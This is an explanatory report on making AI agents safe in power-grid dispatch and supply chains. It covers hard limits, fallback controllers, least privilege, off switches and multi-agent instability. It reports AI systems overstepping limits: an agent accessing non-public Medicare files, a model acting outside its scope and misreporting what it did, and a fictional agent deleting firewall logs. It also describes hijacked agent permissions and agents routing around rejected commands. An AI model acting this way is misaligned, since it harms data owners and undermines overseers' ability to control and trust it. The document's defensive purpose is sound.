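Two simulation studies from 2026 found that safety checks become less reliable when they use false data. Xia (2026) found that checks using the agent's own data approved most unsafe requests once those data were false, while a check with separate meter readings approved far fewer. In *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026), a check became much less reliable when the line ratings in its model were higher than the real ones. Both studies used small test networks, so their exact rates may not apply to a real grid, but checks on a larger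 grid would still depend on accurate data.

A check by a second program, supplier or language model is independent only if it uses data from a different source.

| Decision | Check that shares the agent's data | Check with separate data |
|---|---|---|
| Raise a power plant's output | Another power-flow run on the same state estimate | A reading from the neighbouring utility's end of the line |
| Open a breaker for maintenance | A comparison with the same outage list | A report from the crew at the substation |
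| Reorder an item | Another forecast from the same stock record | A look at the shelf |
| Change a furnace schedule | Another schedule from the same order file | The customer's confirmation of quantity and date |

Separate data sources can still depend on the same communications network or clock. Some errors also need their own checks, since a second meter won't reveal that a line's rating is too high or that a tree has grown underneath it. FirstEnergy flew over its lines twice a year, but the task force concluded that flights don't reliably show how close the trees are and recommended ground patrols as well. Operators can't check every value this thoroughly, so they should focus on those where an error could turn a safe action into a harmful one.

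Checking an agent's data against a separate source is useful only if a disagreement stops the action. On the day of the blackout, the neighbouring utility AEP called FirstEnergy at 14:32 to say that a line between the two companies had tripped and reconnected. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report as wrong or irrelevant. A language model can produce a plausible explanation for almost any discrepancy, so a fixed rule or a person, not the agent, should decide whether to go ahead when the data disagree.

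## Limiting the agent's actions and access

A rule that stops the agent when its data sources disagree can miss a bad plan, because sometimes all the sources are wrong in the same way. The company can still contain the damage with hard limits that the agent cannot change. For example, the program that passes commands to the power plants can reject any command to change output by more than 50 MW. Writing the same limit into the agent's instructions is weaker, because the agent might not follow it.

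### Size, rate and total

Suppose an agent adjusts the output of several power plants around a schedule computed by a solver. It may make one move of at most *a* megawatts per interval, and it may never be more than *B* megawatts away from the schedule. After *n* intervals, its error is at most

$$\min(n\,a,\ B).$$

The agent needs all these limits. With *a* = 50 and no limit on the total, it could move 600 MW in an hour of five-minute intervals. If the total were limited to 200 MW but single moves were not, it could make a 200 MW error in a single move, before anyone had checked.

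The total also needs a fixed starting point. If the software measures it from the plants' output an hour earlier, the agent can move output another 200 MW every hour. The same happens if the solver keeps updating its schedule to match what the agent has done. The software should count commands as soon as the agent sends them. A plant that takes ten minutes to respond still shows its old output, so an agent that relies on those readings might send the same command twice more.

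### How large the limits should be

Grid operators hold reserve, meaning plants and batteries that can raise their output quickly, to cover the largest sudden loss of supply they expect. An agent's limits can be set as a share of that reserve. The figures below are made up, and the right-hand column applies the same reasoning to a company that lets an agent buy goods.

| | Dispatch agent | Purchasing agent |
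|---|---|---|
| Buffer | Reserve for the sudden loss of 1,000 MW | $1 million in cash, in case the largest customer leaves |
| Limit per step | 50 MW per interval | $50,000 of orders a day |
| Total limit | 200 MW away from the schedule | $200,000 of goods ordered but not yet sold |
| Worst error | A fifth of the reserve | A fifth of the cash |
| Bad coincidence | A large plant fails while the agent is 200 MW short | The customer leaves while the warehouse is full of goods for it |
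| Same error in five agents | The whole reserve | All the cash |

The dispatch agent needs four moves to reach its total, so the full error takes at least 15 minutes to build up. If staff stop the agent seven minutes after its first wrong move, the error is at most 100 MW.

The operator bought the reserve to cover the failure of the 1,000 MW plant, not the agent's errors. If the plant fails while the agent is 200 MW short, the grid needs 1,200 MW and has 1,000. Suppose such a plant fails twice a year and the agent is 200 MW short for a total of ten hours a year. If the two are unrelated, they coincide about 0.0023 times a year, or once in 440 years. That is still more than twice the 0.001 extra days of lost load that the operator in the reliability example was willing to accept. They probably coincide more often than that, because a storm that trips a plant also produces the unusual data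 that mislead an agent.

To cover the coincidence fully, the reserve *R* has to satisfy

$$R \ge L + kB,$$

where *L* is the largest loss and *k* is the number of agents that could make the same mistake at once. With one agent, the operator needs 1,200 MW. An operator that holds exactly 1,000 MW has to buy more, accept the risk or set *B* to zero. Withdrawing the agent's permission when a plant fails prevents further errors but doesn't bring back the 200 MW. With several agents, the total should apply to all of them together, which also matters for stability when they react to one another.

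The limits have to guard against the agent doing too little as well as too much. Reserve for a lost plant covers a shortage, but if an agent produces 200 MW too much, other plants must be able to reduce their output. Similarly, a spending limit doesn't stop an agent from ordering too little and leaving the shelves empty. A shop can prevent this by letting the reorder formula place an order whenever stock falls below a set level, whatever the agent has decided.

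### Testing an action before it happens

An action can be small and still overload a line that is nearly full. A separate program should therefore test each action against the physical limits before anything moves. For a dispatch agent, the test could work like this:

1. The program accepts only a fixed form, such as a plant's name and its new output, and rejects everything else.
2. It applies the limits on size, rate and total.
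3. It makes the change in its own model of the grid and computes the flows and voltages.
4. It checks N-1 security in the same model.
5. If every result is within limits, it sends exactly the command it tested, provided that the grid hasn't changed in the meantime.

Without that last condition, two commands could each pass the test but together overload a power line. The equivalent test in a warehouse is whether a frozen delivery will fit in the cold store, and in a steelworks it is whether the furnace will stay hot enough between batches.

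The test can only be as accurate as its model and data, which should come from a different source than the agent's. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a bad proposal will pass. If the test wrongly passes 1% of bad proposals and its mistakes are independent, an agent that submits 20 different bad proposals has an 18% chance of getting at least one through. The program should therefore refer the case to a person after two or three rejections.

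### Simplex: a proven controller in reserve

A feasibility test checks one action at a time, but a series of acceptable actions can leave the system with no good options. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s for a problem of this kind. They wanted to run new control software on real equipment without trusting it. Simplex pairs the unproven controller with a simple, proven fallback controller, and a small program selects which one controls the equipment.

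The decision depends on whether the fallback controller could still rescue the system. At each check, the small program does the following:

1. It reads the state of the system from its own measurements.
2. It works out the worst state the system could reach before the next check if the unproven controller stays in charge.
3. If the fallback controller could still keep the system within its limits from there, the unproven controller carries on.
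4. If not, the fallback controller takes over now, and keeps control until the system is well away from the limit.

Take a power line with a limit of 200 MW. The flow can rise by at most 5 MW a minute, the program checks it every five minutes, and the fallback controller needs two minutes to take effect. After that, it can lower the flow faster than anything else can raise it. The program has to switch when the flow exceeds

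$$200 - 5 \times (5 + 2) = 165 \text{ MW}.$$

If the flow is 165 MW at one check, it can reach 190 MW by the next and 200 MW by the time the fallback controller takes effect. If the fallback is a gas turbine that needs 20 minutes to start, the threshold drops to 75 MW, and the agent can hardly use the line. A faster fallback therefore raises the threshold and gives the agent more freedom, while a better language model leaves the threshold unchanged.

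Simplex works only if engineers know the fastest possible rise and the measurements are right. The fallback controller must also work when needed, and the agent must be unable to block its commands. These last two conditions are easy to overlook because the fallback may sit unused for months.

### Shielding: removing the dangerous choices

Researchers developed shielding for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. A shield removes the choices that could lead to disaster and lets the controller pick from the rest. Engineers identify the dangerous choices in advance by reasoning backwards from the disaster.

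A cold store might have a backup battery whose controller can charge one unit, sell one unit or wait each hour. During a power cut, the cold store uses one unit an hour, and the battery must never be empty. The engineers assume that a power cut lasts at most two hours and that the battery can recharge before the next one.

1. An empty battery is forbidden.
2. One unit in the second hour of a power cut leads to an empty battery, so that is forbidden too.
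3. So are two units at the start of a power cut.
4. A power cut can start at any time, so the battery must always hold at least three units while the grid is working.
5. The shield therefore blocks selling when the battery holds three units, and allows it at four.

Selling the third unit does no immediate harm, and a test of that single action might well allow it. Reasoning backward shows that the sale could leave the cold store without power two hours later. But the guarantee depends on the assumptions, and a three-hour power cut would empty a battery that holds three units.

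Both methods are harder to apply to an agent built on a language model. The battery has a handful of states and three actions, while a real grid has too many combinations to list, so engineers have to simplify it. An agent's actions are also open-ended, so no one can list every email it might send to a supplier and work out where each could lead. Shielding is practical only where the agent acts through a narrow tool, such as one that accepts a charging rate for a battery.

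### When there is no safe fallback

Some decisions already have a good fallback. The reorder formula can take over from a purchasing agent on an ordinary day, and a conventional solver can take over dispatch. But the formula also fails during a port strike, so switching to it then may make things worse.

Stopping an agent isn't always safe. An agent that stops halfway through a switching sequence may leave a substation in a state nobody planned, and a furnace full of molten metal can't be left idle. There may also be no good option left, as on FirstEnergy's grid in the last minutes before the 2003 blackout.

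Manual operation is a fallback only if there are enough people to do it. If an agent places 2,000 orders a day and the remaining planners can handle 300, the company needs another fallback for the other 1,700. Where no safe fallback exists, the agent should only prepare decisions for a person to make, unless the company can create one, for example by adding a battery or keeping more staff.

### What the security agencies recommend

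In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies from seven countries write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. Safety here means protecting people and property from physical harm. The agencies reason that AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information.

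This doesn't exclude agents from all industrial work. An agent can summarise outage requests or suggest a furnace schedule without deciding what is safe. Dispatch is less clear-cut, because the choice between two plants affects only cost until a line approaches its limit, when it also affects safety. If an agent has any role in dispatch, the feasibility test and the fallback controller should make the safety decision.

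In voluntary guidance, CISA and its partners also recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. They want operators to define thresholds at which a system returns to non-AI control, and to remain able to return to conventional automation or manual operation. They warn that AI systems may not meet the safety standards of critical infrastructure, and that international AI standards are mostly aimed at office IT.

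In May 2026, six agencies including CISA followed with guidance specifically on agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It covers IT systems in general and is stricter, limiting agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. But it also describes how to increase an agent's autonomy in stages and calls for human approval of high-impact actions. The strict rule is therefore best read as a starting point while standards mature, though a grid operator who follows it today would not use agents for dispatch.

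For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies propose approval by several agents. Agents that share a model or data can make the same mistake, so a fixed test with separate data is better. Neither document specifies how large an agent's limits should be, so each company has to calculate them itself.

### Who and what the agent can reach

Size limits control what the agent does through its intended tools, while access rights determine which tools and systems it can reach at all. The usual principle is least privilege, meaning an account has only the permissions its task requires.

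The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate the danger with a fictional purchasing agent. To avoid delays, a company gives the agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only at the start. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's permissions. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent did everything.

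A limit on outstanding orders would reduce the loss from such payments but wouldn't protect the contracts. An agent that reorders milk doesn't need permission to edit contracts. The agencies also recommend giving each agent its own identity, using credentials that expire when the job is done, and checking permissions on every request. The agent must not be able to change its own permissions.

In operational technology, predictive models often run close to the equipment. CISA and its partners say language models are typically used in business networks, possibly with data exported from the plant. They prefer designs in which the industrial network sends data out and the AI system has no permanent way in. Some companies do this with a data diode, a device that physically lets data through in only one direction. An attacker who takes over the agent then can't use that connection to reach the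 equipment.

This works well for an agent that only reads, but an agent with write access also needs a path for sending commands back to the control system, which should be as narrow as possible. For example, a gateway could accept one number for one plant, apply the hard limits to it and discard anything else. This is much safer than giving the agent a login to the control system, which would let it use every command available to that account.

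**Logs.** The gateway should also record the agent's actions in a log the agent can't change. The May 2026 guidance describes a fictional agent that installs software updates. When someone asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", it deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. An agent's own report helps investigators learn what it was trying to do, but they also need an independent record of the commands it sent.

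**The off switch.** Staff should be able to switch an agent off by cancelling its credentials and closing the gateway, which works whether or not the agent cooperates. The switch also has to deal with queued orders, scheduled jobs and any other agents this one has started, and bring in the fallback controller. Staff should test and time it regularly. If it takes ten minutes, the dispatch agent can make two more moves in that time, totalling 100 MW.

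### Two cases from 2026

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models, and it had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

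OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of past runs, and emailed the Australian agency responsible on 10 September, 83 days after the event. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay and said the investigation would examine why the government's own systems had not detected the breach (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

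In the second case, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, ahead of a planned October launch. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation. In some tests it also failed to report accurately what it had done, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. At the same time, the model had become less likely to give up before finishing a task. Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence and permission, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

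How well a model stays within its permissions can change from one version to the next. In a test described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. But the British government's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes acted outside its stated scope in simulations without the standard safeguards, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after safety tests raised concerns. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, by which time it had resumed training its most capable models with their internet access cut off, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

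These cases are weak evidence of how often a narrowly connected industrial agent would misbehave. The Medicare agent had an open-ended task and could reach outside websites. A dispatch agent whose only outside connection is a gateway that accepts a number between −50 and 50 could not reach a government portal even if it tried. The scope tests covered other tasks, some without the safeguards that customers get, so the 48% cannot be used as a rate for power grids or warehouses.

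A company shouldn't rely on the agent to respect its permissions, because a new model version may behave differently under the same instructions, while a limit in the gateway stays the same. If the feasibility test rejects a command, a persistent agent may also look for another tool with the same effect, so every route to the equipment has to go through the same gateway.

An agent's access also tends to widen over time. Someone adds web search so that the dispatch agent can read storm warnings, or email so that the purchasing agent can ask about a late delivery. The Medicare agent also only had to look something up. A company can often get the same benefit while giving the agent less access, for example by having a separate program fetch storm warnings from one fixed source and pass them to the agent.

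## Preventing instability when several agents act

Narrow access and tight limits apply to each agent separately. Several agents can each stay within their limits and still destabilise the grid or supply chain they share, because each reacts to conditions that the others are changing. Each decision may be harmless on its own, so a company that checks decisions one by one may never find the problem.

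### Five agents and one shortage

Suppose a grid is 100 MW short, and an agent that controls batteries acts every five minutes to correct half of any shortage or surplus it measures. If it acts alone, the shortage falls to 50 MW, then 25, then 12.5. But if five companies each run a copy of the agent without knowing about the others, each copy adds 50 MW. The total of 250 MW turns the shortage into a surplus of 150 MW. In the next round, each copy removes 75 MW, and the grid is 225 MW short.

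If *n* agents each correct a share *g* of the error *e*, the error in the next round is

$$e_{t+1} = (1 - ng)\,e_t.$$

When *n* agents respond to the same shortage at the same time, and each corrects a fraction *g* of it in every round, the error dies away only if *ng* is below 2. With *g* = 0.5, two agents fix the shortage in one round, three overshoot but settle down, four swing between shortage and an equal surplus indefinitely, and five make the swings larger each round.

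Delay makes this worse. If the agents' readings are one round old, *ng* has to stay below 1. With that delay, two agents produce errors of 100, 0, −100, −100, 0 and 100 MW, and the pattern repeats. In the second round they still see the original shortage, so they correct it again even though it is already gone.

In a real grid, governors and automatic generation control would absorb some of these swings. But in general, the more agents react to the same signal and the older their data, the less strongly each can safely respond. An agent that passed every test alone may therefore cause instability once a competitor starts using the same product.

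### How orders grow along a supply chain

Supply chains have the same problem on a slower time scale, with the lead time as the delay. In *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000) calculated how much a sensible ordering rule contributes to the bullwhip effect. Under this rule, a shop forecasts daily demand as the average of the last *p* days and keeps enough stock, on hand and on order, to cover the lead time of *L* days. With *L* = 2, an order placed at the end of Monday arrives at the start of Wednesday.

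Suppose *L* = 2, *p* = 5 and the shop usually sells 40 a day. One day it sells 50. Its forecast rises to 42 and its stock target from 80 to 84, so it orders 50 to replace the sales and 4 more to reach the new target, 54 in total. Five days later the busy day drops out of the average, the target falls back to 80, and the shop orders 36. Customers bought 10 more than usual on one day, but the supplier sees an order 14 above the usual 40 and later one 4 below it.

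If sales on different days are unrelated, the variance of the orders (the average squared distance from the mean) is larger than the variance of demand by the factor

$$\left(1+\frac{L}{p}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{L}{p}\right)^2 = 1 + \frac{2L}{p} + \frac{2L^2}{p^2}.$$

For this shop, the factor is 1 + 0.8 + 0.32 = 2.12. This is a minimum if the shop also adjusts its safety stock to recent forecast errors. *The Bullwhip Effect*, a book chapter by Chen, Drezner and colleagues on the same work, extends the calculation to several stages. If each company sees only its customer's orders, the factors multiply, and four stages give at least 2.12⁴, or about 20. The swings in orders themselves are then about 4.5 times as large as those in demand. If every stage sees what customers buy, the formula applies only once, using the sum of the lead times.

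| Four stages | Variance of the factory's orders relative to demand |
|---|---|
| *L* = 2, *p* = 5, no shared data | 20.2 |
| Same, but every stage sees customer demand | 9.3 |
| *L* = 1 instead of 2, no shared data | 4.8 |
| *p* = 20 instead of 5, no shared data | 2.2 |

In this example, halving the lead time helps more than sharing data. An agent could therefore stabilise a supply chain by speeding up the paperwork behind each order, without deciding how much anyone orders. Averaging demand over 20 days helps most, but the forecast then takes ten days to reflect half of a lasting rise in demand.

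The formula relies on simplifying assumptions, such as that companies can return surplus stock for free, although simulations suggest that this one matters little. The growth is smaller if busy days tend to follow busy days. In *The Bullwhip Effect in the AR(1) Demand Structure*, Michna (2014) derives an exact value for such linked demand instead of a minimum and disagrees with some of the original conclusions.

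A shop that never changed its stock target would pass customer demand on unchanged, so the amplification comes from reacting to new information. *Characterization of the Bullwhip Effect in Linear, Time-Invariant Supply Chains* gives conditions that predict the effect from the ordering rules alone, regardless of customer demand. But they apply only to rules that respond in proportion to their inputs and stay the same over time. A language model isn't guaranteed to do either, so a company can't calculate in advance how strongly its agents will amplify orders and has to measure it by running them.

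### Four language models play the Beer Game

The usual way to measure this is the Beer Game, a teaching exercise from the 1960s. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide every week how many cases of beer to order. In the version described here, a case in stock costs $0.50 a week and a case owed to a customer costs $1. Orders take a week to reach the supplier and deliveries take two more. Only the retailer sees customer demand, which rises once from four to eight cases a week. People tend to overreact because they forget the beer already on its way.

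In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) had language models play all four roles in a 25-week game and repeated it 30 times under identical conditions.

| Model in all four roles | Mean cost | Worst of 30 runs | Standard deviation | Variation (share of mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | $1,772 | 45% |
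| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | $4,026 | $8,912 | $2,103 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | $406 | 26% |

The paper's text reports variation of 26% to 45%, which leaves out Llama's 52%. With GPT-5 mini and Llama, the worst run cost more than twice the average, although the demand and instructions had not changed.

In the headline result, agents cut costs by up to 80% compared with teams of Georgia Tech students. The best agents averaged $652 in a 20-week version of the game, and the students averaged $3,207. The text attributes this result to Qwen-3 4B, but the results table lists it under Qwen2.5 3B, so it isn't clear which model achieved it.

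A few very poor results also raise the students' average, even though Long and colleagues excluded a game that cost $208,920. The median student team spent $1,735. The best agents spent 62% less than that, but only slightly less than the best student team, which spent $696. GPT-5 mini without any help averaged $2,142, less than the students' mean but more than their median. In the 25-week game, the six student results that count range from $1,583 to $14,755. The paper gives their average as $6,739, although the listed costs average $6,239. Their median is about $3,500, again lower than GPT-5 mini's mean.

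### Agent bullwhip

The classical bullwhip effect concerns how orders vary from week to week within one game. Long and colleagues also compare orders for the same week across repeated games, and call the growth of this run-to-run variation "agent bullwhip". The variation can grow from the retailer to the factory, and over time at a single company.

They found both in 30 games with Qwen-3 4B. The retailer's order in a given week was nearly the same in every game, but the distributor's and the factory's varied widely, and varied more in later weeks. A slightly larger order early on changes the stock, backlog and deliveries that every later decision depends on.

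To separate the agents' own variation from the effect of demand, the paper splits the variance of an order *q* into two parts, where *D* is the path of customer demand:

$$\text{Var}(q) = \text{Var}\big(E[q \mid D]\big) + E\big[\text{Var}(q \mid D)\big].$$

Say a season is equally likely to be calm or busy, and an agent orders 100 cases on average in a calm one and 140 in a busy one. The difference in demand accounts for a variance of 20² = 400. If the agent's orders also have a standard deviation of about 10 cases when the same season is repeated, that adds 10² = 100. Better demand forecasts can reduce the 400 but not the 100.

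In one experiment, customer demand stayed at four cases every week, which makes the first part zero. Orders still varied from run to run, and the variation again increased towards the factory. A simple rule with a fixed stock target would settle on four cases a week in every run here. Companies most need a comparison with such a rule, since they probably use one already, but the study compares the agents only with students.

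Long and colleagues also prove that this noise accumulates in a simplified supply chain. If each agent's stock target varies randomly with variance σ², and each stage multiplies the variance it receives by at least Γ, the variance at stage *k* is at least

$$2\sigma^2\,(1 + \Gamma + \dots + \Gamma^{k-1}).$$

The factor of 2 appears because an agent that aims too high one week orders too much, then orders too little the next week to correct for it. With a typical error of five cases and Γ = 1.2, the retailer's orders vary by about seven cases and the factory's by about 16. Even if no stage amplified the variation (Γ = 1), the factory's orders would vary by 14 cases. The proof assumes that the agents' errors are unrelated, which is doubtful when all four use the same model.

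### What made the agents steadier

The study tested several remedies. For the 20-week game, this is how they changed the average cost:

| Change | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget cap | −39% | −25% | −41% | −3% |
| Every agent sees current customer demand | −38% | −18% | −25% | −7% |
| Both | Not reported | −25% | −49% | −10% |
| More specific wording of the goal | −44% | +22% | −15% | +70% |

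A budget cap stops an agent that has run out of beer from placing a huge order. In the 25-week game, a cap lowered Qwen-3 4B's average cost by 22% and its worst cost by 45%, and reduced the variation from 26% to 12%. The cap was twice the total customer demand, which the researchers knew in advance. A company would have to estimate demand, and a cap based on last year's sales could block the orders needed in an unusually good year.

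Sharing more data did not always help. Five weeks of demand history with an analysis of its volatility cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69%, but the more advanced models did worse with it than with the current week's demand alone. Data on stock and deliveries in transit helped little and often increased the bullwhip effect.

The weaker models improved a lot when asked to minimise "the weighted average of backlog and holding costs" instead of total costs. The paper calls the effect on advanced models negligible, but its figures show costs rising by 22% for GPT-5 mini and 70% for Qwen.

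Long and colleagues tested voting by asking the model 10 or 100 times for each order and using the most common answer. The orders varied about as much as when they used its first answer, and taking the median gave similar results. The researchers conclude that the model has no stable ordering policy, so asking it repeatedly reproduces the same poor reasoning.

Training the model with reinforcement learning worked best. The researchers ran Qwen-3 4B in all four roles through many simulated games with random demand. After each batch, they adjusted the model to make the cheaper decisions more likely. In the standard game, which has a different demand pattern from the training games, the average cost fell from $1,585 to $952, the variation from 26% to 13%, and the cost of the worst run from $2,847 to $1,353. Adding a budget cap to the trained model brought only a small further gain.

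In the successful version, the researchers trained one model on the pooled experience of all four roles, and each role then used it separately with only its own data. When they instead trained four separate models, each on its own role's costs, the supply chain did worse than with no training at all. This is a problem for independent companies, because each would probably train an agent on its own costs.

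### Do stronger models solve the problem?

A second study, *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), tested larger models. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and two DeepSeek models played 20-week games with random demand of zero to eight cases, and the researchers repeated each set-up 32 times. They mainly wanted to see whether language models can stand in for people in experiments.

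GPT-5's orders were steadier than GPT-4.1's, with an average variance of 31 compared with 58, but the variance grew by about 74% along the supply chain with both models. Like people, all the models gave too little weight to beer already on its way.

Replacing a single agent with a stronger one at the wholesaler, distributor or factory lowered that agent's own costs but raised the total for all four agents. Jiang and colleagues explain that the stronger agent optimises harder on a distorted picture of demand. An upgrade helped only at the retailer, which sees real customer demand, and the benefit there was small. A company could therefore upgrade its agent and see its own costs fall while its suppliers' costs rise.

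In this study, sharing every stage's stock and backlog reduced the variance for all the models, including a drop from 31 to 14 for GPT-5. Long and colleagues found that sharing similar data often made results worse. The two studies used different models and demand patterns, and neither explains why their results differ. A company should test which data help its own agents before it connects them.

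Jiang and colleagues also tried a conventional rule that adjusts its stock target based on average recent demand. It showed no statistically significant bullwhip effect. They consider this a weakness because the rule doesn't behave like a person, but it would be an advantage for a company that wants steady orders.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to real supply chains. The game has one product and one supplier per company, and companies cannot ask each other why an order has doubled. An agent that could ask might avoid the worst mistakes. But real networks also have more links and more disruptions, which Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the game leaves out. Earlier studies cited by Long and colleagues found that students and experienced managers perform similarly in this game, so the use of students is less of a concern.

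The models are also small or ageing. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70%, so the cost figures will probably be out of date soon. The amplification finding may hold for longer, because the effect was no weaker with GPT-5 and part of it comes from delays and missing information that no model can remove. Thirty runs are too few to find rare disasters.

### A simulated grid with too many capable players

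For grids, the closest evidence is a working paper without formal peer review from RAND, an American research organisation. In *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) simulated a grid as a game between two types of company. Generators choose how much power to produce, and aggregators, which manage the consumption of many customers, choose how much to use. Each company seeks its own profit, but all pay a penalty when production and consumption don't match.

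The players move one at a time, in random order. They usually pick the option with the highest payoff but occasionally pick a worse one. A conventional player considers only options close to its current choice, while an AI-equipped player considers every option. RAND ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps each, with one, three, six, ten or twelve AI-equipped players of each type.

A few players with a full range of options helped the system reach a good state faster. As their number grew, more simulations dropped into a much worse state and stayed there. Such a player can make a very large mistake that the next players may be unable to compensate for. Conventional players acted as a buffer because their mistakes were always small.

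It is unclear at what number of AI-equipped players the drop begins. Tapia and colleagues write that six of each type still worked well, but the graph they cite is the one for three, and elsewhere they list the graph for six among the unstable cases. Three other advantages caused no such drop: moving more often, losing contact less often and picking the best option more reliably.

According to Tapia and colleagues, the harm occurs only when the AI's actions are unconstrained, a significant share of operators use it, and it occasionally makes an inefficient choice. They say their results are specific to their algorithm and settings, and they couldn't fully reproduce the earlier study on which they based the game.

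The simulation contains no language model and no power lines that could overload, and "AI" means only that a player has a longer list of options. Many real grids also have a central solver that dispatches the power plants, which would correct much of the mismatch. An operator therefore can't use the results to determine how many agents a grid can tolerate. The results do support limiting the size of each move, which works for the same reason as the conventional players' narrow choice. The drawback is that when the AI-equipped players were also limited to nearby options, the system was stable but settled at a lower level than with a few unrestricted AI-equipped players.

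### When agents make the same mistake

The random mistakes in RAND's game are at least independent. Agents that use the same model and read the same news may all be wrong in the same direction. If *n* agents each have a typical error of σ, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), the typical error of the total is

$$\sigma\sqrt{n\,\big(1+(n-1)\rho\big)}.$$

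Suppose 100 shops each order about 10 cartons too many or too few. If the errors are unrelated, most of them cancel, and the total is off by about 100 cartons. If they are identical, the total is off by 1,000. Even a correlation of 0.1, which would be hard to notice when comparing two shops, raises the total error from about 100 cartons to about 330.

Agents can also act in unison when none of them has made a mistake. If 200 battery agents all start charging when the price falls below $30, they add a large load to the grid at once. Each purchase is sensible on its own, but together they make the price jump, and all the agents may then stop charging. A supplier that sells the same agent to many companies can create this problem without any of its customers knowing.

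### Ways to keep the system stable, and what they cost

The example of the five battery agents shows how the main remedies differ. The numbers are megawatts of shortage, negative for a surplus, and all readings are up to date.

| Arrangement | Start | 5 min | 10 min | 15 min | 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | −150 | 225 | −338 | 506 |
| At most 50 MW per move | 100 | −150 | 100 | −150 | 100 |
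| At most 10 MW per move | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One agent acts per round | 100 | 50 | 25 | 13 | 6 |
| A coordinator gives each agent a fifth of the task | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

**Action limits** stop the swings from growing, but with a limit of 50 MW the swings never end. Like the total limit in the reserve example, the limit per move has to suit all the agents together, and if they belong to different companies, only the grid operator can set it. The limits also slow the response. With 10 MW per move, the five agents would need half an hour to correct a shortage of 300 MW.

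**Staggered timing** lets each agent see what the previous one did. It is also slow, and it works only if the effect of one move shows up in the readings before the next agent acts. Where nobody can assign turns, agents could wait a random time before responding. Taking turns does not protect against large mistakes, since RAND's players made them while moving one at a time.

Sharing demand data cut the variance in the four-stage calculation by more than half, but it requires the retailer to reveal its sales to its suppliers, who may use them in the next price negotiation. A false sales figure would also mislead all four companies at once, whereas without sharing it would reach the factory only through the other companies' orders. Sharing data also doesn't remove the agents' own run-to-run variation.

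**Diverse methods** make identical mistakes less likely, but they give the company several systems to test and update. The gain may also be small, just as separately written programs turned out to share many failures. Mixing weak and strong models is not enough, judging by the upgrades that raised total costs in the Beer Game. Using a conventional formula at some stages makes more sense, because it gives the same output for the same inputs and doesn't use news as an input.

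**Central coordination** gives the best result in the table, and dispatch already works this way where one solver sets the output of all the plants. Battery agents could submit offers to that solver instead of each reacting to the shortage. But everyone would then depend on one program and its data. If its readings were one round old, a coordinator that didn't account for its earlier commands would cause the same endless swings as the two agents at the beginning. In supply chains, companies would also have to let someone else decide their orders, as some already do under vendor-managed inventory. Training agents together and running them separately is less centralized, but it still requires the companies to pool their cost data.

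Operators can watch for instability in records they already have. In a supply chain, each company can divide the variance of the orders it places by the variance of the orders it receives. If the ratio stays well above 1, the company is amplifying swings in demand. On a grid, the warning sign is a series of corrections that keep changing direction. The operator should then reduce the size of every agent's moves simultaneously, because if agents cut back one after another, the others react to each change.

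## Keeping people able to intervene and answerable

To reduce every agent's moves at the same moment, someone has to see the swings, understand them and have the power to act. Stopping a single agent that is about to open the wrong breaker requires the same oversight. Companies often promise this oversight as "a human in the loop", but the phrase is vague. That person could be approving each action, watching and ready to shut the agent off, or reading a report the next morning.

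### Approval, supervision and review

Under approval, the agent proposes an action and nothing happens until a person accepts it. This is feasible only if

$$t_{\text{read}} + t_{\text{check}} + t_{\text{effect}} < t_{\text{available}},$$

where the right-hand side is the time between the proposal and the moment the action has to work. Under supervision, the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. That person has to notice an error before the damage grows too large. The dispatch agent with a total limit of 200 MW can reach it in 15 minutes, so a supervisor who needs 20 minutes to notice adds nothing to the limit. Under review, a person looks at the agent's actions afterwards, which is enough for errors that cost little or that someone can still undo.

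| Decision | Time before harm | Suitable form |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency control after a plant fails | Seconds | No person can act in time. Engineers set the rules beforehand and review events afterwards |
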